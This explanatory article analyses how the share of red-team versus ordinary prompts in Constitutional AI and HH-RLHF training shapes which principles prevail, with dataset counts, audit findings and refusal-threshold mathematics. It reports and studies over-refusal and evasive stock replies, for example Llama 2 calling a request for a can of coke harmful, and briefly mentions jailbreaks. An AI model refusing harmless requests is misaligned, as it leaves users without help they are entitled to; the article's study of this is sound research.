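# How the mix of harmful and ordinary prompts shapes which principles win in constitutional AI feedback

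## What are red-team prompts, helpfulness prompts and constitutional AI feedback?

Constitutional AI is a method of training language models in which a model, rather than a person, judges many of the answers. The judging model uses a constitution, a written list of instructions called principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method as a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers.

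A principle affects training only through the prompts and answers a model applies it to. A constitution might have one principle that favours harmless answers and another that favours useful ones. If a prompt asks for help with a burglary, the harmlessness principle will usually separate a good answer from a bad one. If it asks for help with a spreadsheet, both answers are probably harmless, so the choice between them depends mostly on the usefulness principle. The same constitution can therefore train different behaviour depending on the prompts. Experiments are needed to show how large this effect is, and how much of it comes from the proportions of prompts rather than from something else in the training.

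A red-team prompt is a message written to provoke a harmful answer, while a helpfulness prompt asks for ordinary help, advice or information. The prompt mix of a training stage is the proportion of each kind.

### From a harmful answer to a revised one

The 2022 procedure starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. Such a model follows most instructions, including bad ones. In the worked example from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack.

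The researchers then instruct the model to point out whatever is harmful, unethical or illegal in its own reply. The model writes in its critique that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the researchers tell it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. In the new reply, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

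Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. This stage used 16 principles, all about harmlessness, and the researchers drew one at random for each of the four rounds per red-team prompt. Because the draw was random, the principle sometimes fit the prompt badly. In one example, the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By its first revision, the model had already condemned theft and suggested food banks, and in its second critique it found nothing to correct. In the fourth critique, apparently written under a principle about young children, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for them, and its last revision explained that stealing is wrong. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques were often inaccurate. In large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to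 harmlessness scores, and they kept the critiques mainly for transparency.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired output. The researchers trained a pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text, to reproduce the revised replies. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on the helpful-only model's replies to helpfulness prompts, without critique or revision. The constitution therefore applied only to red-team prompts at this stage.

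### How a principle becomes a label

The second half of the procedure uses the constitution to compare answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a red-team prompt. For the wifi request, one might be a flat refusal and the other an explanation of why the neighbour would object. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and picks the better answer. This choice, called the label, is the AI feedback. The prompt, the two answers and the label form one comparison.

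The label need not be all or nothing. The researchers read off the probability that the feedback model gives to each option and rescale the two so that they sum to one:

$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the feedback model puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, the label is 75% in favour of A. These graded labels worked much better than plain wins and losses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose. The reasoning usually committed it to one answer, which drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, because without that limit the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

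This stage had its own 16 principles, again with one drawn at random per comparison. One favours the answer more typical of "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". Some warn against preachy or overreactive answers, and three mention helpfulness. The feedback model applied even those three only to red-team prompts. In this original design, the researchers used AI labels only for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

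### How people labelled the rest

Those human labels came from an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The dataset is called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Crowdworkers chatted with a model through a web interface. At each turn they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there.

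The project used two versions of the interface. In the helpfulness version, workers gave the model ordinary text tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply. For the harmlessness labels, the researchers counted the other reply as the better one.

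*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for having workers pick the worse reply. A model's replies vary from one sample to the next, so showing two at a time doubles a worker's chances of catching a bad one. Each choice also yields a labelled pair for training. The drawback is that red-team conversations tended to get worse turn by turn, leaving few examples of good replies to harmful requests.

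Ganguli and colleagues gave the red-team workers loose instructions. They asked them to make the model "behave badly", gave a short list of example topics, and asked them to avoid obvious profanity and keep each attack to one topic. The workers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the harmlessness labels reflect the instincts of a fairly small group. The labels are also noisy. Even after discarding comparisons in which the worker had only the faintest preference, Bai, Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

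The use of two separate interfaces is probably this dataset's most important feature for studying prompt mixes. Neither task required workers to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. One group of comparisons rewards help on ordinary requests and the other rewards caution on hostile ones, so the balance between help and caution depends on how much of each group a developer trains on.

### Preference models and their scores

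Comparisons are too few and too slow to guide reinforcement learning directly, so developers use them to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Constitutional AI trains one preference model on AI labels for red-team prompts and human labels for helpfulness prompts, so the same model has to score answers to both kinds of prompt.

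A score means nothing by itself. What carries information is the difference between the scores of two answers, which Bai, Jones and colleagues turn into a probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two scores. Equal scores give A a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

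Bai, Jones and colleagues checked the formula's predictions against comparisons that the model had not trained on. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very closely. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, so its favoured answer won somewhat more often than the gap in scores implied. They also found that preference models became less reliable at high scores, which is a problem because reinforcement learning trains a model to produce high-scoring answers.

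Researchers often compare whole models using Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. The gap between two models' scores corresponds to how often judges prefer one model's answers, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points.

During reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai, Jones and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, but set it so low that they suspected it might be unnecessary. This stage needs no new labels, only prompts, which a language model can write in bulk.

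Prompts enter constitutional training at supervised fine-tuning, in the comparisons for the preference model, and in reinforcement learning, and the prompt mix can differ at each stage. When interpreting an experiment, it matters which stage's mix was changed. Adding red-team comparisons changes the preference model itself, while adding red-team prompts to reinforcement learning changes only how often the model is trained on requests where the preference model rewards caution.

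When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said its training approach had "evolved significantly" since it first trained Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. Claude now generates conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The model therefore helps produce the prompts as well as judge the responses.

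### Evasiveness and over-refusal

Training that leans too far towards caution can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Evasiveness means avoiding a sensitive subject with a stock reply instead of engaging or explaining. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, "How do we get rid of homeless people?" It replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond". Their constitutional model responded to the same question by criticizing its wording and then discussing affordable housing, shelters and addiction treatment. The stock reply harms nobody, but the researchers criticize such replies for being unhelpful and hiding the model's reasons.

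Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls it exaggerated safety and gives the example of someone asking where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2 replied that the request was harmful and illegal, and that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. The question is a borderline prompt, meaning a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or subject. Another example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

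Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 such prompts by hand. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways to do it. Those figures are for the model with its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Without the system prompt, outright refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. Much of the over-refusal in this case came from the system prompt, so a high refusal rate is not by itself evidence about the training data.

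Definitions of over-refusal also vary in breadth. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) restricts the term to refusals of requests that sound harmful but are benign. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applies it to refusals of any benign prompt, and reports very low rates on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. The same model can have quite different over-refusal rates under the two definitions, since most benign prompts look nothing like an attack.

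Evasiveness is about how a model replies, while over-refusal is about whether it should have refused at all. A bare "I can't answer that" in response to the wifi request would be evasive but not an over-refusal, because the model is right not to help. Llama 2's answer about the can of coke is an over-refusal but not evasive, because it gives a reason, though a wrong one. A reply can also be both, as when Anthropic's model trained on human labels was asked for the best career path for a woman and said only that it was unable to provide responses to this.

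*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, makes a similar distinction by recording compliance separately from the reason a reply gives. It classes a stock reply as bare non-compliance, separate from refusals that cite the model's abilities, a policy or ethics. Over-refusal cannot be identified from the reply alone because it depends on the request. A test of harmless borderline prompts will miss a model that stonewalls only on harmful requests. A test of harmful requests that records only compliance will give "I can't answer that" the same mark as a carefully explained refusal.

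## What mix of prompts did published constitutional training use?

Anthropic's two 2022 papers seldom state the prompt mix as a percentage, but they give enough counts to work it out for nearly every stage of training. The constitutional run took its helpfulness labels and its first red-team prompts from the same collection effort that produced the human-labelled data.

### The falling share of red-team data in HH-RLHF

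Bai, Jones and colleagues collected HH-RLHF in three phases, with a better model talking to the crowdworkers each time. In the base phase, workers talked to a language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had just read sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the second phase, the same model wrote several answers at a time, most often 16, and a preference model trained on the base data picked the best. In the online phase, workers talked to models trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

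| Phase | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons | Red-team share of the phase | Red-team share of all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44k | 42k | 49% | 49% |
| Best of several answers | 52k | 2k | 4% | 31% |
| Online | 22k | none | 0% | 27% |

The researchers reported the counts, and the percentages are calculated from them. The base data has an almost even mix of helpfulness and red-team comparisons, while all three phases together have about 2.7 helpfulness comparisons for every red-team comparison. Models described as "trained on HH-RLHF" can therefore have quite different mixes in their training data, depending on which phases the developer used.

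About 95% of the red-team comparisons come from the base phase, when the model was weakest, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. Raising the share of red-team data from this collection therefore probably also raises the share of comparisons between two poor answers.

The phase counts from Bai, Jones and colleagues give 44k red-team comparisons for the first two phases together, but they put that total at 42k when describing a later experiment. They do not explain the gap. One likely reason is that they usually held back 5% of the data for testing, which would leave about 42k for training. The released dataset is consistent with this, with 42,537 red-team comparisons for training and 2,312 for testing. Either way, the red-team share for those two phases changes by only about one percentage point.

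A conversation typically supplied about four comparisons, so the 44k red-team comparisons came from roughly 11,000 conversations. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 137k prompts from the first two phases and 369k written by a model, but they don't break down either group by type. They say they increased the fraction of helpfulness prompts at this stage but don't give the new fraction.

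### The constitutional run, stage by stage

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues began with 42,496 red-team prompts and 135,296 helpfulness prompts, all written by people. Red-team prompts made up 24% of this set. They then showed a pretrained model a few red-team prompts and had it write 140,335 more, for a total of 182,831. Because they added no model-written helpfulness prompts at this stage, the red-team share rose to 57%.

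The table below follows the mix through the three stages. The percentages are calculations from the paper's counts, not figures that the researchers report.

| Training stage | What is counted | Red-team | Helpfulness | Red-team share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers to imitate | 731,324 (182,831 prompts, 4 revisions each) | 270,592 (135,296 prompts, 2 answers each) | 73% |
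| Preference model | Comparisons | 182,831 | 135,296 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts | 673,973 | 609,596 | 53% |

The first two rows use the same prompts. The supervised red-team share is higher because the researchers trained on all four revisions of each red-team answer but sampled only two answers per helpfulness prompt. The 73% is a share of answers, not words. If helpful answers were longer than revised refusals, which seems likely, the red-team share of the text was somewhat lower.

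For reinforcement learning, the researchers added 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts, all written by a model. This brought the mix closer to even and meant that a model had written about 86% of the prompts available at this stage. Red-team prompts made up 53% of that pool, but their share in training was the same only if training sampled the pool uniformly.

Every reinforcement learning run in the paper used this same pool of prompts, including the runs based on human harmlessness labels, so the prompts used in reinforcement learning cannot explain a difference between the constitutional model and the human-feedback model. The data used to train their preference models still could, since the constitutional preference model had about four times as many red-team comparisons as the whole of HH-RLHF.

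### The overall mix and the prompts that principles judged

The 57% in the table is the share of the preference model's comparisons that were labelled under the constitution. Crowdworkers labelled the rest for helpfulness. All of the prompts on which the feedback model applied the principles were red-team prompts.

The same is true of the critiques and revisions in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, no model's prompt included the principles, and they affected the scores only through what the preference model had already learned.

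If the researchers had added 100,000 ordinary prompts about spreadsheets and recipes to the preference model's data, with crowdworkers choosing the better answers, the red-team share of comparisons would have fallen from 57% to 44%. The constitution would have had less influence on the final scores, but its principles would still have applied only to red-team prompts.

If the feedback model had labelled the same 100,000 prompts with randomly drawn principles, the overall red-team share would still have been 44%, but the red-team share of prompts judged under the constitution would have dropped from 100% to 65%. The feedback model would then have applied principles that mention helpfulness to ordinary requests as well.

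The first of these changes shows what happens when constitutional labels make up less of the data. Only the second can show whether the prompts determine which principle prevails within the constitution, and the 2022 run provides no evidence on that question. Later runs that used a constitution drawn from public input, or principles from a project called C3AI, also used harmful prompts.

### What the red-team half contains

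Anthropic classed prompts as red-team data by how it collected them, so they are not necessarily harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that the harmlessness half was much less uniform than its name suggests.

The red-team prompts were grouped by similarity into ten clusters. Most had clear themes, such as theft, drugs, violence or racist language. One was labelled "irrelevant" because its prompts, including a question about whether time flows only forward, would not lead a model to say anything harmful. Elsewhere in the data, a worker assigned to attack the model asked what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

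The constitutional run's human-written prompts came from the same red-teaming work, so they probably included some harmless ones too. A model wrote the rest by imitating human examples. "Entirely red-team" therefore probably meant mostly harmful prompts with some harmless ones mixed in. The audit gives no figure for the harmless share.

The auditors also read the answers that crowdworkers had preferred. They developed three categories on 400 conversations and then labelled a random 10% of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations:

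| Preferred answer | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The model declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The model fails to perform, for instance by misunderstanding, repeating the question or writing nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | The model goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion, but the other answer was worse |

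In one conversation, a supposed detective asks for help pinning a murder on a homeless man. The preferred answer suggests choosing a different homeless person, while the rejected one suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

These categories require considerable judgment. The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, most of them only once. A second labelling of 400 conversations agreed moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the overall proportions barely changed. Even allowing for a lot of error, good refusals were a small minority of the preferred answers.

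This matters more when a developer trains a model to imitate the preferred answers, because the model will copy their faults. A preference model learns from the difference between two answers, so a comparison between a bad answer and a worse one still gives it some information.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models without extensive safety training to imitate the preferred answers. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate preference model. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' collection of borderline prompts, which also includes a set of unsafe prompts.

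| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full HH-RLHF | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full HH-RLHF | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full HH-RLHF | 16.0% | 44.2% |

Raising the share of red-team data from zero to about 26% produced many refusals, many of them misplaced. But the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in confused replies. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologized and said it did not understand the question. This looks more like imitating the unhelpful answers than being too cautious.

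Another version of the experiment suggests that the content of the red-team data matters as well as its share of the mix. The auditors removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "Jewish". Both words appear more often in the red-team data. This removed 4% of the training data. Even if every removed comparison had been a red-team one, the red-team share would have fallen only from 26% to 23%. Yet GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts dropped from 33.7% to 23.2%.

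The result is only suggestive. GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts (49.2%, down from 61.2%), so part of the change was a general decline in refusing. OPT improved less, and Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts than before. The link with identity terms is clearer in a separate test, where GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans but 30% of those containing the word "young".

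The constitutional run reused only the prompts, not the poor answers, because its own model wrote new answers and a feedback model labelled them. Many other developers used the whole dataset, which Chehbouni and colleagues say has been used to train more than 200 models. Unless those developers rebalanced it, about one in four of the comparisons they took from it came from red-teaming, a share that resulted from Anthropic's collection schedule rather than from any test of what worked best.

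### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report their mixes in more detail than was usual in 2022. *ReSI* (2026), which covers repeated rounds of safety training, gives separate counts of harmful and benign prompts for each stage. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports the composition of its preference data.

| Recipe | Training stage | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
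|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReSI*, one configuration | Supervised fine-tuning | 14,481 | 4,098 | 78% |
| *ReSI*, same configuration | Reinforcement learning | 1,185 | 1,059 | 53% |
| *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* | Preference training | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

These are general safety-training recipes, so they show what researchers now disclose rather than which prompts a constitution was applied to. They show no sign of a standard mix. One *ReSI* configuration resembles Anthropic's 2022 run, with mostly harmful prompts in the supervised stage and a nearly even split in reinforcement learning. Other *ReSI* configurations differ widely, and in one supervised run harmful prompts made up only 28% of the data.

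Reproducing or interpreting an experiment requires the number of examples as well as the percentages. The Arabic study also tested supervised mixes with 5% to 30% refusals, but its records no longer contain the number of examples behind each ratio. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the amount of training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports both the fixed counts (1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples) and the share of general data, which it varied.

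Labels such as "benign" also need checking, as they did in HH-RLHF. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a training collection of about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, of which about 207,000 are labelled benign. A developer could draw a different mix from this collection. The researchers made the benign prompts by replacing the dangerous words in harmful ones with safe words. Safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they disagreed with a "benign" label, it was often because the altered prompt still read as harmful. A training mix may therefore contain more harmful prompts than its published counts suggest.

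Reports on training with written principles need to disclose the prompts as well as how the answers were judged. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the open Swiss model Apertus, describes the judging well. Another model, Qwen3-32B, read an eleven-article charter in full and scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter. The developers used this judge for prompts on controversial issues, which are neither attacks nor everyday requests for help.

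The Apertus developers also surveyed people about the charter. Respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as the most important by a wide margin, and also ranked preventing harm highly. The scoring instructions do not give the articles numerical weights, so regardless of the survey ranking, each article's influence depends on the judging model and on which questions the developers give it.

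Anthropic's recent account of training Claude describes the kinds of data in more detail than their proportions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "vast majority" of Claude 4's training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was ordinary chat without tools. The baseline for the post's own experiments was mostly benign tasks such as maths and coding, with "a small amount" of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness data. The post gives sizes for individual experimental datasets, including one of 3 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), but no ratio of harmful to ordinary prompts for a production model. This is one company's post, so it does not show that every large developer keeps its mix private.

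A simple ratio of harmful to ordinary prompts may no longer describe constitutional training well, as that 3-million-token dataset also shows. Kutasov and colleagues divided Claude's constitution into sections and had Claude write prompts for each one. In each prompt, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude then rewrote its answer with the relevant section in view. The users ask for advice in good faith, so these are not red-team prompts, but each one still raises a question of harm. Because the prompts are based on the constitution, how developers divide the document and how many prompts each section gets help determine how often each principle comes into play.

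## How can the mix of prompts decide which principle prevails?

The 2022 constitutional run doesn't show how the same principles would have worked on a wider range of requests, but the mix could plausibly matter in at least three ways. Red-team prompts may more often produce pairs of answers that differ in harmfulness, so that harm-avoidance principles can decide between them. They may also make refusal the safer choice when a request's purpose is unclear. And a stock refusal may be easier to learn than a good answer.

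### What it means for a principle to dominate

A principle can dominate in three ways. It can supply most of the training signal, by being the reason for the result in most comparisons with a clear winner. It can prevail in conflicts, so that when two principles support different answers, the trained model gives the one supported by the dominant principle. Or its effects, such as refusals and warnings, can be most of what users notice in the model's behaviour.

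The principle that supplies most of the training signal does not always prevail when principles conflict. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals made up less than 5% of the examples, yet the two larger models gave safe answers to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, so a small share of the data was enough to settle most conflicts between helping and refusing. Conversely, a harm principle could supply most of the signal without ever overriding an accuracy principle, if the less harmful answer always happened to be the more accurate one. Someone who used the resulting model only for spreadsheets might not notice the harm principle's influence.

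Behaviour is the easiest of these to measure, but a single score can mislead. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models with similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have. A test of refusals that reported only overall accuracy could hide the same difference.

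### A principle needs two answers it can tell apart

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that a preference model learns only from the gap between two answers' scores. If a principle gives no reason to prefer either answer, the label will be close to 50% and will not teach the preference model to favour either.

Take an invented constitution with three principles, about harm, accuracy and accessibility (being easy to follow). The feedback model draws each one equally often. Suppose the principles separate the two answers at these rates:

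| Principle | Red-team prompts | Helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 80% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 50% |
| Accessibility | 5% | 30% |

To find a principle's share of the signal, average its two rates according to the prompt mix and divide by the total for all three principles. If every prompt is a red-team prompt, the total is 80 + 20 + 5 = 105, and harm's share is 80/105, or 76%. Other mixes give different shares:

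| Red-team share of the comparisons | Harm | Accuracy | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| 0% | 6% | 59% | 35% |

The mix of prompts can change which principle prevails even when the constitution and the odds of drawing each principle stay the same. Harm supplies more signal than accuracy once red-team prompts exceed about 43% of the mix. When all the prompts are red-team prompts, accessibility supplies almost no signal, because two replies to a burglary request seldom differ much in how easy they are to follow.

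The arithmetic counts every separated comparison equally, which is only roughly right. With a graded label $q$ for answer A, and a current score gap $d$ in A's favour, training pushes the gap by an amount proportional to

$$q - \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

At the start of training, the gap is zero and the second term is 50%. A 90% label then pushes the gap four times as hard as a 60% label, and a 50% label does not push it. Once the model has learned to favour A, a 50% label pulls the gap back towards zero.

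Principles that don't bear on a prompt therefore dilute the ones that do. Suppose the harm principle gives response A a 90% label and the other two principles give it 50%. The average is about 63%. A is still preferred, but the score gap is 0.55 instead of the 2.2 that the harm principle alone would have produced.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues limited labels from written-out reasoning to 40–60%, which makes equal counting more reasonable. No principle can have more influence at the start of training than a 60% label allows, however strongly the feedback model prefers one response.

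This account assumes that a principle's separation rates stay the same as the mix changes, but they may shift because the model being trained writes the answers. If it learns to refuse every red-team prompt, both answers will be refusals and the harm principle will separate them less often. The account also assumes that a larger share of the signal gives a principle more influence over the final model, which is doubtful when principles conflict. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) treats an overall preference as a non-linear combination of preferences on each criterion, so adding up shares may not predict it.

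### When principles disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) present the closest published theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affected a label but is missing from the preference model's input. HH-RLHF is one of their examples, because the combined data does not record which standard a worker applied.

Standard preference training provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule, if data is unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers, with the hidden context averaged out. The ranking therefore depends on how often an answer wins, regardless of how much better it is.

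A compromise answer can lose when the feedback model applies one principle more often than another. Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, and the possible answers are a stock refusal, a careful answer about how locks work and when to call a locksmith, and full instructions. A harm principle ranks them in that order, and a helpfulness principle ranks them in reverse. If the feedback model applies the harm principle in 60% of comparisons, the refusal wins 60% of the time, the careful answer 50%, and the full instructions 40%.

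The careful answer stays at 50% whatever the proportions, because it ranks above one rival and below the other under each principle. It can never come first on its own, so changing the proportions only switches the winner between refusing and giving full instructions.

Averaging the scores for each answer would give a different result. Suppose the refusal scores 10 under the harm principle, the careful answer 9 and the full instructions 0, while under the helpfulness principle they score 0, 5 and 10. The careful answer then has the highest average whenever the harm principle's share is between about 36% and 83%. This invented example shows why a shift in the mix could change behaviour abruptly even when a sensible compromise exists.

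Graded labels should soften the problem. If the feedback model assigns 55% to the refusal and 45% to the careful answer, the label preserves how small the difference is. This might be one reason graded labels worked better in the constitutional run, though Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspected the simpler explanation that the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

How hidden the context is depends on where the disagreement arises. A preference model's input includes the prompt, which often indicates what kind of worker supplied the label. A request for a bomb recipe, for example, almost certainly came from red-teaming. Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest that their preference models may first classify the data in roughly this way and then choose a score. But when a feedback model uses one of 16 principles drawn at random, the prompt doesn't indicate which one. The Borda result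 should therefore apply more directly to conflicts between principles on a constitution than to the split between helpfulness and red-team data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained preference models on parts of HH-RLHF. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer, and recorded how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one. For ordinary requests, they measured how often it agreed with crowdworkers about which of two answers was more helpful.

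| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers describe the combined set as half helpfulness and half harmlessness comparisons. The model trained on it stayed close to the helpfulness-only model on ordinary requests, where the prompt makes the relevant standard fairly clear. On jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, it fell about midway between the other two models. This fits the idea that the two standards are averaged mainly when the prompt doesn't show which one applies. But the experiment compares only three mixes and measures scores rather than the behaviour of a trained assistant.

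The same researchers built a preference model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the model preferred the harmful answer for only 13.4% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The combined data evidently contained information about where the two standards disagree, some of which was lost when each answer got a single score.

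### Prompts that could be either kind

Some requests are hard to classify. "How do I get into a locked car?" could come from a thief or from someone who has left the keys inside. If a model cannot distinguish the two, the best policy depends on how often each kind of person asks.

Let $p$ be the red-team share of the prompts, $a$ the gain from refusing a harmful request, and $b$ the loss from refusing a harmless one. Let $f_H(x)$ be how common a prompt like $x$ is among harmful requests, and $f_B(x)$ how common it is among harmless ones. Refusing pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

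$$p\,f_H(x)\,a > (1-p)\,f_B(x)\,b$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{f_H(x)}{f_B(x)} > \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the prompt is of harmful requests than of harmless ones. The right side is the threshold for refusing. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks (2026)* gives the same kind of rule for classifiers in general, where the threshold is a ratio of losses times a ratio of class frequencies.

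If the two mistakes are equally bad ($a = b$), the threshold is 2.33 when 30% of prompts are red-team prompts and 0.43 when 70% are. Suppose the question about the locked car is twice as common among harmful requests as among ordinary ones. The model should then answer it at 30% and refuse at 70%, switching when red-team prompts make up a third of the mix.

By contrast, the mix has little influence on a request for help with a spreadsheet formula, because the wording is already strong evidence that the request is harmless. If such a request is a thousand times more likely to appear among harmless prompts than among red-team prompts, the model should refuse it only when more than 99.9% of the prompts are red-team prompts.

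Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, can turn the threshold into refusal rates. It treats the apparent harmfulness of harmful and harmless requests as two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called $d'$. It measures how well the model separates the two kinds. With curves of equal width, the best threshold lies at a distance

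$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a}$$

from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive $c$ means the model is reluctant to refuse. Apart from notation and the cost terms, this is the result derived in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026). Because the formula divides by $d'$, the same change in the mix moves the threshold less when the two kinds are easier to separate, and fewer prompts lie near it.

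For equally costly mistakes, the formula gives these refusal rates:

| Separation ($d'$) | Harmless requests refused, at 30% red-team | Harmless requests refused, at 70% red-team | Harmful requests refused, at 30% red-team | Harmful requests refused, at 70% red-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 64% | 36% | 91% |
| 2.4 | 6% | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 96% | 99% |

The middle row uses a realistic separation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports an average $d'$ of about 2.4 across 13 models, measured with harmful requests and the borderline prompts from XSTest. This figure describes the models' refusals rather than what they can recognize. It also depends on the test questions, and three of the models received only 28 to 30 requests each.

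They also compared system prompts. The average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, while $d'$ changed much less. So a model's readiness to refuse can change without much change in its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the illustration, raising the red-team share from 30% to 70% changes $c$ by about 0.7 at a $d'$ of 2.4, nearly three times the difference between the two kinds of system prompt.

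The mix of prompts and the gains and losses from refusing affect the threshold only through their product. With an even mix, doubling the gain from refusing a harmful request has the same effect as raising the share of red-team prompts from 50% to 67%. Refusal rates alone therefore cannot show whether a model is cautious because it saw too many attacks or because its judges rewarded refusals too generously.

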